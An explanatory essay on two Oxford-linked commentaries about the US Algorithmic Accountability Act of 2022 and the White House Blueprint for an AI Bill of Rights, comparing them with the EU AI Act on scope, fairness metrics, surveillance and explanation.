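# The Oxford Digital Ethics Lab on the US Algorithmic Accountability Act and the AI Bill of Rights

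## What were the two American documents, and who at Oxford analysed them?

In 2022 and 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, co-wrote two short commentaries on American attempts to govern automated decisions, in which software helps decide, for example, who gets a loan, a job interview or a flat. In *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) compared a bill before the US Congress with the AI law that the European Union was then drafting, and judged the bill pragmatic but too modest. In *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hine and Floridi (2023) examined a White House white paper and judged its vision promising, but thought private companies would probably ignore it unless Congress backed it with legislation.

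The bill would have created legal duties for companies if Congress had passed it. The Blueprint created none for anybody.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the bill in February 2022, as S. 3572 in the Senate and H.R. 6580 in the House. It reworked a 2019 bill of the same name. According to the Office of Representative Clarke's *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), the sponsors spoke with dozens of experts and advocacy groups between the two bills, and rewrote the text partly to clarify which algorithms and companies the law would cover. The text grew from about 15 pages to about 50. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), a bill tracker's record, lists ten backers in the Senate and forty in the House, all Democrats. The House and Senate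 versions both died in committee.

The bill defines an automated decision system as any software or other computational process whose output "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", according to the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), a plain summary from the office of Senator Baldwin, one of the co-sponsors. The definition covers machine learning, ordinary statistics and presumably a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants. It excludes web hosting, data storage and other "passive computing infrastructure".

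The bill's definition of an automated decision system covers an enormous amount of software, but the bill applies only when a system is used in a critical decision. A critical decision affects whether a consumer can get something important, or its cost or terms. The bill lists jobs, housing, health care and family planning, schooling and vocational training, financial and legal services, and essential utilities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could add other services by regulation if they had a comparable effect on someone's life. The bill doesn't cover a music app's recommendations, because they involve no critical decision. It does cover an automated system that sets the interest rate on a car loan, even if the lender turns nobody away, because the rate affects the loan's cost.

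A company that uses automated systems to make critical decisions has to comply, as a "covered entity", if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than one million people, households or devices. For companies that supply those systems, the thresholds are much lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. The lower thresholds matter because a large firm may well buy its decision software from a small one, and can't assess much without the small firm's help. A company that met either set of thresholds within the previous three years stays covered. These rules apply only where the FTC has jurisdiction, which excludes government agencies and banks.

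Suppose an online lender that is not a bank has $80 million in yearly receipts, and its loan officers have always decided applications themselves. It now wants to license a credit-scoring model from a software firm with $8 million in receipts and let the score decide most cases. The bill covers both companies, the lender as user and the software firm as supplier. Neither would have duties the day the bill became law, because it instructs the FTC to write the regulations that would impose them.

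Before using the model, the lender tells the software firm that it is a covered entity. It writes down how loan officers decide now and what it hopes to gain by replacing them. It documents the data behind the model and tests the privacy risks and the model's performance, including whether performance differs by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, where it has that information. It also consults its own staff and independent outsiders, such as technology experts and representatives of affected groups, though only "to the extent possible".

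Going live does not end the work, since the bill defines an impact assessment as ongoing study. The lender keeps testing. It examines whether a rejected applicant can contest, correct or appeal the decision, or opt out of the automated process. Suppose it discovers that the model turns down older applicants with sound credit histories. If it judges that a likely material negative impact, it has to attempt to eliminate or reduce it. It has to train the relevant employees about such impacts and consider whether to rule out some uses of the model. Where it can't carry out a part of the assessment, it records which part and why; Office of Senator Baldwin staff explain this allowance by the youth of the practice, which has no settled norms for what is "good enough". The lender keeps its records for three years after it retires the model. (Baldwin's summary gives five years, but the bill's text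 has three.)

The bill would require the lender to look for harms and try to reduce them. It sets no error rate or gap between groups above which the lender must stop using the model. Existing law on credit discrimination would still apply separately.

Most of the assessment stays in the lender's own files, unless it chooses to publish. The FTC receives a summary report, which covers:

- the decision at stake and the purpose of the model
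- the data and where it came from
- how the model performs
- whom the lender consulted
- how far applicants can understand and contest the result
- the likely harms and what the lender did about them
- the parts of the assessment it left undone

The FTC would build a public repository from these reports. An applicant could look up the lender's system there, see the sources of its data and some high-level performance figures, and find any procedure the lender has for disputing a decision. The agency would also publish a yearly report on trends across the summaries it received.

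Under the bill, a lender that skipped its assessment would have been committing an unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC's usual ground for acting against a company. State attorneys general could also have sued on behalf of their residents after notifying the FTC. The summary from Baldwin's office mentions no right for the rejected applicant to sue. To make enforcement practical, the bill would have given the FTC a new Bureau of Technology, with 50 expert staff under a chief technologist, and 25 more people for its enforcement division. State and local laws would have remained in force.

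### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President and is not a regulator. In October 2021 it announced that it would draw up "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". After a year of public engagement, it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022 (EPIC, *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document*, 2022). The document is 73 pages long (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022).

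Those pages set out five principles. Under their official names, they are:

1. Safe and Effective Systems. Developers should consult the communities concerned, test a system before deployment and go on monitoring it afterwards.
2. Algorithmic Discrimination Protections. Designers and deployers should work actively against discrimination, for instance with equity assessments at the design stage and protection against proxies (data that can stand in for race or another demographic feature).
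3. Data Privacy. People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
4. Notice and Explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it affects them.
5. Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback. People should be able to opt out of the automated system and deal with a human instead.

Each principle comes with an argument for why it matters, a set of expectations for automated systems, and examples of how to put it into practice. Hine and Floridi interpret the text's use of "you" as a deliberate choice to address readers as members of the public, whereas a trade regulator would address them as consumers.

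The White House used a two-part test for scope. A system must be automated, and it must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Rights include free speech, voting and privacy; opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment; and critical resources and services include health care, social services and government benefits. The lender's credit model clearly meets the test. The Blueprint has no size threshold and covers the public sector as well as the private, so it also applies to a welfare office's fraud detector, which the bill would not have covered.

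That breadth imposes no burden, because nobody has to comply. In its legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes the Blueprint as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation, bind federal agencies, or create rights that anyone can enforce in court. The principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, and the disclaimer specifically mentions law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. Police, for example, may need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Agencies may also find some principles wholly or partly inappropriate to their missions. An applicant rejected by the lender's model could cite the fifth principle and ask for a human, but the Blueprint would not require the lender to agree.

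### The European proposal

Both commentaries compare the American documents with the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time and became law in 2024. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Minimal-risk systems would face no new duties; the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) gives spam filters and video games as examples. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or helps to evaluate evidence. Before selling one, the provider would have to show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on data,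 documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Commission explained that most providers of stand-alone systems would do this assessment themselves, but that remote biometric identification would need an outside assessor, as would AI safety components in products that already require one. The provider would then enter a stand-alone system in a public EU database, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents to national authorities. The draft lists credit scoring as high-risk, so the rules would cover the lender's model too, but most of the duties would fall on the software firm that built it.

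### The lab and the authors

The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) launched its Digital Ethics Lab on 17 May 2017, with Floridi, its professor of philosophy and ethics of information, as head. The lab's stated purpose was to identify the benefits of digital innovation and avoid or reduce its risks. Its subjects included algorithms, data governance and cyberconflict, and it aimed from the start to advise on policy as well as publish.

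It is less clear when Floridi stopped running the lab. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* lists him as director from May 2017 to June 2021 and as professor until July 2023. But Exeter College's June 2023 announcement, *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University*, still calls him the lab's director. If the institute's dates are right, he had left the post before either paper appeared.

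Neither paper's byline mentions the lab. On the 2022 paper, Jakob Mökander and Prathm Juneja list the Oxford Internet Institute, David Watson lists the Department of Statistical Science at University College London, and Floridi lists both the Oxford institute and the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna. On the 2023 paper, first author Emmie Hine lists only Bologna, and Floridi again lists both. Floridi is therefore the connection to the lab, and "the Oxford group" is a loose name for co-authors at three universities.

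Mökander and colleagues cite earlier articles in which Mökander and Floridi had discussed the American bill and, with others, the EU proposal. Hine and Floridi had already compared American with Chinese AI policy. The Oxford institute's page lists Floridi as a past member of the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, and the Commission derived the EU proposal's requirements for high-risk systems from that group's ethics guidelines. The page also names Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent, the European Commission and British public bodies among the funders of his research. None of this discredits a reading of a public text that anyone can repeat, but readers may want to know it when weighing a comparison between the EU and the US.

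Both papers appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. Mariarosaria Taddeo has been its editor-in-chief since 2016, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*, an undated university page, lists her as deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab.

Mökander and colleagues call their paper a "commentary", and Hine and Floridi call theirs a "Comment". Each fills eight journal pages, including references. The authors read the documents closely, compared them with foreign counterparts, and drew on other people's research for claims about fairness metrics or American politics. They did not interview officials, survey companies or test software.

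## What did the 2022 paper say the American bill and the EU AI Act could learn from each other?

Mökander and colleagues thought the EU should learn from three features of the American bill: it covers automated decision systems instead of "AI", it regulates critical decisions, and it requires companies to examine the process they are replacing. They also criticized the bill for not covering government agencies and small firms, for leaving fairness and "performance" undefined, and for using vague wording in many places. Most of this advice is consistent with the two texts, though several of the details are wrong.

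Mökander and colleagues began with what the two proposals share. Both require checks before and after a system goes into use, which makes sense for software that changes after release. They warned that such checks can turn into box-ticking, but expected them at least to leave a paper trail and prompt some ethical thought inside companies. In *Obligations to assess*, a survey of four proposed or enacted laws, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) also found that the American impact assessments and the European conformity assessments have developers track much the same things. One of their examples was capAI, a tool for European conformity assessments that Floridi and Mökander helped write. It has many of the same basic parameters as existing impact assessment tools.

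Mökander and colleagues also wrote that neither act "seeks to prohibit or limit the use" of automated decision systems. This is wrong about the EU. Article 1 of the Commission's draft, which the Council of the EU (2021) circulated to member states for comment, lists "prohibitions of certain artificial intelligence practices" among the law's subjects. According to *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis of the draft by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, Article 5 would have banned some kinds of manipulation, by subliminal techniques or by exploiting people's vulnerabilities, besides social scoring and police facial recognition. A compromise text from the Council in 2021, before the paper appeared, extended the social scoring ban to private companies. Perhaps Mökander and colleagues meant only that neither act bans automated decisions in general, and ALLAI did consider the manipulation ban very narrow. But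 their comparison leaves out a large difference, since the EU would have banned some systems outright and the bill would have banned none.

### What the EU could copy

Mökander and colleagues thought the bill's main merit was its vocabulary. Suppose the online lender from the previous section replaces its machine learning model with a fixed formula that adds points for income and deducts points for each recent change of address. The formula could treat renters as unfairly as the model did, and the bill covers both. Under a law about "AI", the lender and the regulator would first have to argue about whether the formula is AI. Mökander and colleagues advised the EU to adopt the American term because they thought it would avoid that argument, would not become outdated as the technology changes, and would keep distracting debates about machine consciousness out of the law.

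The EU kept the term "AI system". The final Act defines one as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. "Varying levels of autonomy" fits the authors' view that automation is a matter of degree. But the lender might escape the Act by using a formula that somebody wrote by hand, which arguably infers nothing. The American definition is better here, although it isn't obvious whether a score that a loan officer glances at and ignores "serves as a basis" for a decision.

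Mökander and colleagues argue for regulating critical decisions because the harm may lie in how an organisation uses a system as much as in the system itself. The same credit score has different effects at a lender whose officers often overrule it and at one where nobody reviews it. The bill therefore requires companies to assess the whole "augmented critical decision process", including the people involved. This is a good argument, but they overstated the contrast with Europe, since the EU draft also identified high-risk systems largely by their use. The bigger difference was that the EU draft placed most duties on the system's builder, which may know little about how a lender's officers use the score.

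The EU did move closer to the bill on this point. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a system on the list of high-risk uses does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Software that sorts the lender's applications by date could qualify for this exemption, but a score that settles most cases could not. The final Act also requires a lender to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness, much as the bill would have required an assessment from the company making the decision. Whether the paper influenced either change is unknown.

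The remaining merit is that the bill considers the process the software replaces. Human loan officers have prejudices too, so a model's decisions are worth comparing with theirs. Mökander and colleagues read the bill as requiring companies to "compare the performance" of the new system with that of the old process. Section 4(a)(1) only requires a company to evaluate and describe the old process, not to run both on the same applications and compare the results.

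Suppose the officers wrongly rejected 30% of creditworthy older applicants and the model wrongly rejects 20%. The lender might discover the 20% by testing the model. But it could describe its old process at length without estimating the 30%, and then nobody would know that the model was an improvement. That estimate would be hard to make, because lenders rarely find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the EU wanted the benchmark that Mökander and colleagues praised, it would have to write a stricter rule than the American one.

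### Who escapes the bill

The American bill doesn't cover government agencies because the FTC has no jurisdiction over them. Mökander and colleagues pointed to tools that help local governments choose which families to investigate for child welfare, where a mistake can do far more damage than a refused loan. They were right about the gap, but to close it Congress would have needed a different enforcer or new powers for the FTC, as well as deleting the word "companies". Oduro and colleagues described another route, through public purchasing. California's Assembly Bill 13 encouraged companies bidding to supply automated decision systems to state agencies to submit an impact assessment with the bid. That bill had been stuck in the state senate since August 2021.

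Small firms were a harder case. Mökander and colleagues accepted that compliance costs weigh more on them, and that expensive rules can protect the giants in a market from new competitors. But someone whom a small lender turns down unfairly is no better off for the lender being small. They also feared that large companies would avoid oversight by contracting their decisions out to small ones. They preferred what they saw as the European model, with the same requirements for everybody and extra support for small firms. (They wrote that the EU's requirements cover all automated decision systems. In fact the heavier duties cover only high-risk ones, whatever the size of the firm.)

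The bill partly addresses the worry about outsourcing. It sets lower size thresholds for suppliers, which Mökander and colleagues left out, and under these the lender's software firm would have duties of its own. A supplier with $4 million in receipts and $20 million in equity would have none, although the large lender would still have to assess its own use of the software. The larger gap is that a lender with $40 million in receipts, modest equity and data on half a million people could make every decision by machine without having any duties to the FTC under the bill.

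The EU has since gone further in the direction that they recommended. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the final Act to let small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply simplified technical documentation on a standard form. It also extends simplified quality management, previously open only to microenterprises, to small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked enterprises. That condition makes it harder for a big company to claim the concession through a small affiliate.

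### Fairness and "performance"

Mökander and colleagues thought the bill aimed at both equal treatment and equal outcomes for different groups, and called this "a hardly achievable aspiration". They based this reading partly on a public statement by Senator Hirono, a co-sponsor, that consumers "deserve fair and equitable treatment". The bill itself is less ambitious, since it sets no limit on the gap between groups.

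They backed the criticism with a claim about three definitions of fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions. Demographic parity means that each group has the same approval rate. Equality of opportunity means that qualified people have the same approval rate in each group. According to the paper, these are "mutually exclusive in all but the most trivial problems". For demographic parity and equality of opportunity, that is false. Here is a lender that satisfies both:

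| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 45 | 30 |
| Other applicants approved | 5 | 20 |
| Total approved | 50 | 50 |
| Creditworthy share of those approved | 90% | 60% |

The lender approves 75% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, which is equality of opportunity, and 50% of all applicants in each group, which is demographic parity. But it makes 15 more bad loans than it would have if it had approved only 5 uncreditworthy applicants in group B, as it did in group A. A loan that someone can't repay may hurt the borrower as well as the lender. Individual fairness also suffers, because an uncreditworthy applicant has a one-in-three chance of approval in group B and a one-in-eight chance in group A. The three definitions may still conflict in this case, but the lender can meet both equality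 of opportunity and demographic parity.

The paper's citation for the claim is a 2018 piece by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. The theorem behind it, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved, concerns a different set of conditions. They considered scores that estimate a probability, such as the probability that an applicant will repay, and asked for:

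- calibration within groups: of the people who get a score of 80%, about 80% repay, in each group separately
- balance for the positive class: people who will repay get the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class: people who won't repay get the same average score in both groups

No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same share of people who repay. A little algebra shows why. Let *y* be the average score of the people who will repay and *x* the average score of those who won't. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. For the applicants in the table, this gives:

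Group A: 60*y* + 40*x* = 60

Group B: 40*y* + 60*x* = 40

The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so a lender would have to score everyone who will repay at 100% and everyone else at zero, which no real lender can do.

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the demand for equal average scores across whole groups, a version of demographic parity, as a separate matter, so their theorem doesn't support the sentence in the 2022 paper. It does support the more modest point a legislator needs, that reasonable demands for fairness can conflict and somebody has to choose between them. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, critics showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while defenders showed that its scores were calibrated for both. Both can be true. Settling for approximate fairness doesn't generally resolve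 the conflict, and neither does going back to human loan officers, because the theorem applies to any method of assigning scores. A lender can still get part of what it wants, since Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalising one kind of error between groups, such as wrongful rejections, but not more than one.

The paper makes a stronger point about the word "performance", which the bill leaves companies to interpret. Mökander and colleagues imagined a system that gives loans to the same proportion of each group but discriminates in the size of the loans. If the lender in the table approved 50 people in each group and lent an average of $20,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B, its approval rates would look fair, but group A would receive two and a half times as much money. The bill would help the FTC somewhat,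 because its definition of a critical decision includes the terms of a loan as well as access to one, and the lender would have to state which metrics it used. But an official would still have to notice that loan size was missing from those metrics.

Oduro and colleagues saw the same gap but were less concerned about it. The bill does not say whether companies should use the "four-fifths rule" or some other measure. That rule, a common American test, treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The researchers called this lack of clarity "not a failure" but work for developers, lawyers, officials and affected communities to do later. They also doubted that statistics alone would find the worst harms, so they valued the bill's consultation requirement.

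The table suggests that they had a point about not fixing the measure in the statute. The lender that made 15 fewer bad loans would approve 35 people in group B against 50 in group A, a ratio of 70%, and would fail the four-fifths rule. Whether it should fail is a policy question, and the answer may differ between loans and health care. But until the FTC settled on measures, each company would choose its own, as Mökander and colleagues worried. They presented all their criticisms as places where Congress could learn from the EU, but they named no European solution to this one. The obvious remedy is for the FTC to set minimum measures for each type of critical decision.

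They also predicted that companies might stop collecting data on race or sex to avoid the analysis, since the bill requires it only where a company "has information". The bill's text supports this prediction, because Section 4(a)(12) accepts a lack of demographic data as a reason for leaving part of an assessment undone if the data are too sensitive to collect, infer or store. A lender could cite privacy as its reason for not checking how its model treats older applicants.

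Europe had a version of this problem too. Oduro and colleagues pointed out that many European data practices bar the collection of the demographic data needed to test for discrimination. The final Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and the 2026 amendments extend this permission to companies that use such systems, and to other AI systems. Companies may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The new provision allows the lender to use sensitive data in this way but does not oblige it to look for bias.

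Mökander and colleagues cited research showing that algorithms designed to discriminate can pass standard fairness audits, so even good data might not be enough to detect discrimination. No rewording of the bill would fix this.

### Vague wording and late standards

Mökander and colleagues found the bill much less specific than the EU proposal. They acknowledged that some of this is normal, because Congress usually leaves details to agencies. But they overstated the difference when they said that the bill leaves the FTC to determine what companies must submit after an assessment. Section 5 already lists eleven items for the summary report, though the FTC could ask for more and decide on the format. Oduro and colleagues described these requirements as "clearly outlined" and thought the difficulty would be making the reports understandable to the public.

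The paper's complaint about phrases such as "to the extent possible" is fairer. A company that must consult affected groups only to the extent possible can decide that very little is possible. According to the summary from Senator Baldwin's office, companies must tell the FTC whom they consulted. This is a partial safeguard, because a lender that consulted nobody would have to disclose that. Congress could easily have tightened the consultation requirement by defining what counts as a good excuse, or by telling the FTC to define it.

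In December 2026, the high-risk duties that Mökander and colleagues held up as a model of specificity still do not bind the software firm. The European Union said it postponed them because of delays to the technical standards companies need to know how to comply with the final Act, and to the national authorities needed to supervise them. For listed uses such as credit scoring, the duties should have applied from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A credit model such as the lender's, if lawfully on the market before its deadline, can also stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

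### From "algorithmic accountability" to "digital governance"

Mökander and colleagues concluded that the American effort was pragmatic but "too modest", and not only because of its gaps. The bill protects people as consumers, but automated decisions also affect them as citizens. An impact assessment also does not settle which criteria a decision-maker may legitimately use, such as whether a lender should be allowed to mark people down for their postcode or their friends' debts. The lender could document and test either practice thoroughly, report it to the FTC and continue using it.

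They proposed moving beyond minimal "algorithmic accountability" and starting from a positive vision of the society that automated decisions should serve. Mökander and Floridi had already named this shift in the title of a two-page note in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *From algorithmic accountability to digital governance* (2022). In the longer paper, digital governance means public mechanisms that let organisations "strike justifiable trade-offs" within the limits of law and commercial viability.

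That is much vaguer than anything they criticised in the bill. They did not say who would judge whether a trade-off is justifiable, what would happen to a company that made a bad one, or which institution would write down the vision. Leaving the trade-offs to organisations is also hard to reconcile with their complaint that companies could define "performance" to suit themselves. The postcode question shows why they wanted more than paperwork, but a legislator who agreed with them would still not know what to put in the next bill.

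## What did the 2023 paper find promising and missing in the AI Bill of Rights?

Hine and Floridi liked the Blueprint's focus on the uses of automated systems instead of AI itself, its inclusion of harm to communities as well as individuals, and its recommendation that companies and agencies explain decisions in plain language. They thought its definition of an automated system was too broad and its language on surveillance too loose. They also thought it lacked banned uses, measures to promote innovation, a clear basis for audits and any mention of the environment. They were largely right about surveillance, though they didn't discuss the exceptions for police, which would have been their best evidence. Some of what they thought missing is in the document.

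### Whom should AI benefit?

The paper's method comes from earlier work by Floridi's circle on the "Good AI Society", their term for a government's vision of what AI should do and for whom. In 2018 Floridi, Taddeo and three colleagues compared the American, EU and British visions. Hine and Floridi took two questions from a later comparison of China and the EU, which they had written with Huw Roberts and others: whom does the government want AI to benefit, and how does it plan to get there? They also drew on their own *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (2022). Their answers, simplified, were:

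| Vision | Whom AI should benefit | How |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Diverse populations | A more diverse workforce building AI |
| First Trump administration | The US and its allies, but not China | American innovation and "American values" |
| The Blueprint | Individuals and communities in the US | Voluntary principles and action by federal agencies |
| EU | Individuals | Public and private development, coordinated across member states |
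| China | Society, with stability ahead of individual rights | Initiatives for particular technologies throughout government and industry |

According to the 2023 paper, the Blueprint revived the Obama administration's interest in fairness but pursued it in a quicker way. Developers can consult the people a system will affect before launching it, whereas changing who works in the software industry is slow. The Blueprint left out the rivalry with China. But the Biden administration announced new sanctions on China's semiconductor industry soon after the Blueprint's release, so the omission may reflect the priorities of one advisory office more than those of the government.

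Comparing a white paper with European and Chinese laws is also problematic. The White House office could promise the public a great deal because the Blueprint imposed no legal duties, while European legislators were negotiating duties that companies would have to meet. The Blueprint's more generous wording is therefore weak evidence that the US government was willing to do more for the public.

### Uses, communities and a very broad definition

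Like Mökander and colleagues, Hine and Floridi wanted governments to regulate what people do with software, and they called the Blueprint's scope test a step in the right direction. But they criticized the Blueprint's definition of an "automated system" as anything that uses computation to determine outcomes, help with decisions, collect data or "otherwise interact with individuals and/or communities". They pointed out that this could describe almost any system with a user, and that only the word "meaningful" limits the scope.

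Hine and Floridi left out the next sentence of the definition, in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy excludes passive computing infrastructure, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act does. Even with that exclusion, the definition is too broad, since it still covers a spreadsheet. The Blueprint's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", which the office never defined. Instead, it gave examples that include smart home systems, wellness apps and virtual reality training at work. Hine and Floridi expected the word to limit the Blueprint to AI in critical applications, but the examples go well beyond that. This breadth does little harm in a voluntary document, especially as the office wanted precautions in proportion to the risk, but a statute would need something closer to the bill's list of critical decisions.

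The 2023 paper praised the Blueprint most for its attention to communities, which the Blueprint defines to include neighbourhoods, families, Indigenous groups, social networks and people who share a trait. In one of the Blueprint's examples, an algorithm for deploying police kept sending them to neighbourhoods they already visited, even where crime was not highest, because it learned from earlier arrests. The neighbourhood as a whole has a serious complaint in such a case, even though one stop too many may not give a resident a complaint worth bringing.

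Hine and Floridi called this focus on community-level equity unique internationally, though they compared the US with only the EU and China. Haven (2022) also praised it in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint*, because American law has mostly protected individuals and ignored harms to groups. She was writing for Data & Society, a research institute that had recommended a focus on communities during the public consultation, so her approval is unsurprising.

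Neither commentary mentions how little the Blueprint offers a community that has been harmed. The office wrote that communities deserve redress, but the human review in its fifth principle is for individuals. It described no procedure for an over-policed neighbourhood to seek a remedy collectively.

### Surveillance

According to the Blueprint, organisations should avoid surveillance unless it is "strictly necessary to achieve a legitimate purpose" and "proportionate to the need". Hine and Floridi thought this wording left room for real-time surveillance in public areas, and that the burden would fall on groups the authorities already watch closely. They cited the activist Albert Fox Cahn, who had called the document a blueprint for normalising AI surveillance, and mentioned criticism that its approach was closer to China's than to the EU's.

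Hine and Floridi were right about public streets, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also advised against any continuous surveillance in workplaces, public schools and "public accommodations" (businesses open to the public, such as hotels and restaurants). It opposed monitoring protests, speech or voting in ways that limit those rights. The paper mentions the general protection for civil liberties but not the list of places. The comparison with China also needs qualifying because, as the office itself noted, American government surveillance is subject to legal requirements and judicial oversight. Hine and Floridi described Chinese privacy law as permitting mass surveillance in the name of national security.

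Hine and Floridi compared the AI Bill of Rights with the EU's AI Act while the Act was still being negotiated. They wrote that the Act "may ban" biometric identification both live and after the fact, with exceptions for finding victims or perpetrators of crime and preventing imminent threats. They took this from a news report on a debate in the European Parliament. The Commission's original draft covered only live identification by police. According to IAPP's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*, it made exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating people accused of crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. Member states then widened the exceptions, while the Parliament tried to narrow them. Elsewhere in their paper, Hine and Floridi cited the member states' draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation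 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which CDT Europe, a digital rights group, thought weakened the ban. If they had also used that draft when discussing surveillance, the gap between Europe and the US would have looked smaller.

The EU's final AI Act bans live biometric identification by police in public places except where it is "strictly necessary", the same phrase as in the Blueprint. But the EU limits this exception to a closed list of purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, and makes it subject to a procedure.

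Suppose police want to scan every face in a railway station to find one man. The Blueprint would let them judge for themselves whether the purpose was legitimate and the scan proportionate. The final EU Act requires the country to have already passed a law allowing such scans. If the man is a suspect, his alleged offence must also be on the Act's list of serious crimes and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, which would include murder but not shoplifting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the remaining steps. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start scanning first and request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

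The rules are looser if the police search the station's recordings afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to first identify a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. Every search must have some link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Hine and Floridi thought the EU might ban this after-the-fact identification, but the EU regulated it instead.

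Amnesty International thought the final deal far too weak, and accused the EU institutions of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". The ban does have gaps. It doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers' faces on its own behalf to catch thieves, though the shop would face the duties for high-risk systems, and European data protection law also applies. The Blueprint is stricter here, since it advises against continuous surveillance in businesses open to the public, but its advice is unenforceable. The European bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them.

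Hine and Floridi could have made a stronger case by discussing the legal disclaimer near the front of the Blueprint. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, called the exemption for law enforcement perhaps the document's greatest limitation and asked for an addendum with guidelines for police. It noted that facial recognition can lead to false arrests and that people of color bear much of the risk. Brookings slightly overstated the exclusion of law enforcement, because the Blueprint's list of relevant systems includes predictive policing, licence plate readers and live facial recognition. But the disclaimer leaves every lawful police activity untouched, so the Blueprint does not stop police from scanning the station if the law allows it, however strictly anyone reads "strictly necessary".

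The paper's related claim, that the Blueprint "does not forbid any applications", is true in the sense that a non-binding document can't forbid anything. Lance Eliot, whose commentary in JURIST's *US Releases an AI Bill of Rights* is the source for the claim, more cautiously called the document "seemingly silent" on bans. But the White House office did name uses it thought nobody should allow. The clearest case is systems designed to violate other people's safety, such as stalking technology. The office also opposed selling sensitive data and letting software intervene directly in sentencing or medical care without human consideration. The Blueprint lacks a separate list of prohibited practices like the EU's, which grew during the negotiations, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The American prohibitions are scattered through the technical guidance, where a legislator could easily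 miss them.

### Explanations and "fully transparent" models

Hine and Floridi thought the Blueprint's general approach to explanation could be better than the rules in Europe or China. The office wanted organisations to publish plain-language documentation of a system and to tell people how and why the system contributed to a decision about them. It also wanted each explanation to fit its audience and purpose, so a rejected borrower who wants to appeal would get a different explanation than an expert checking the model would.

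The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "meaningful information" about the logic of some automated decisions, but scholars disagree about what that means. Floridi co-wrote a 2017 article arguing that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require an explanation only when a decision has a major impact on someone's rights and interests.

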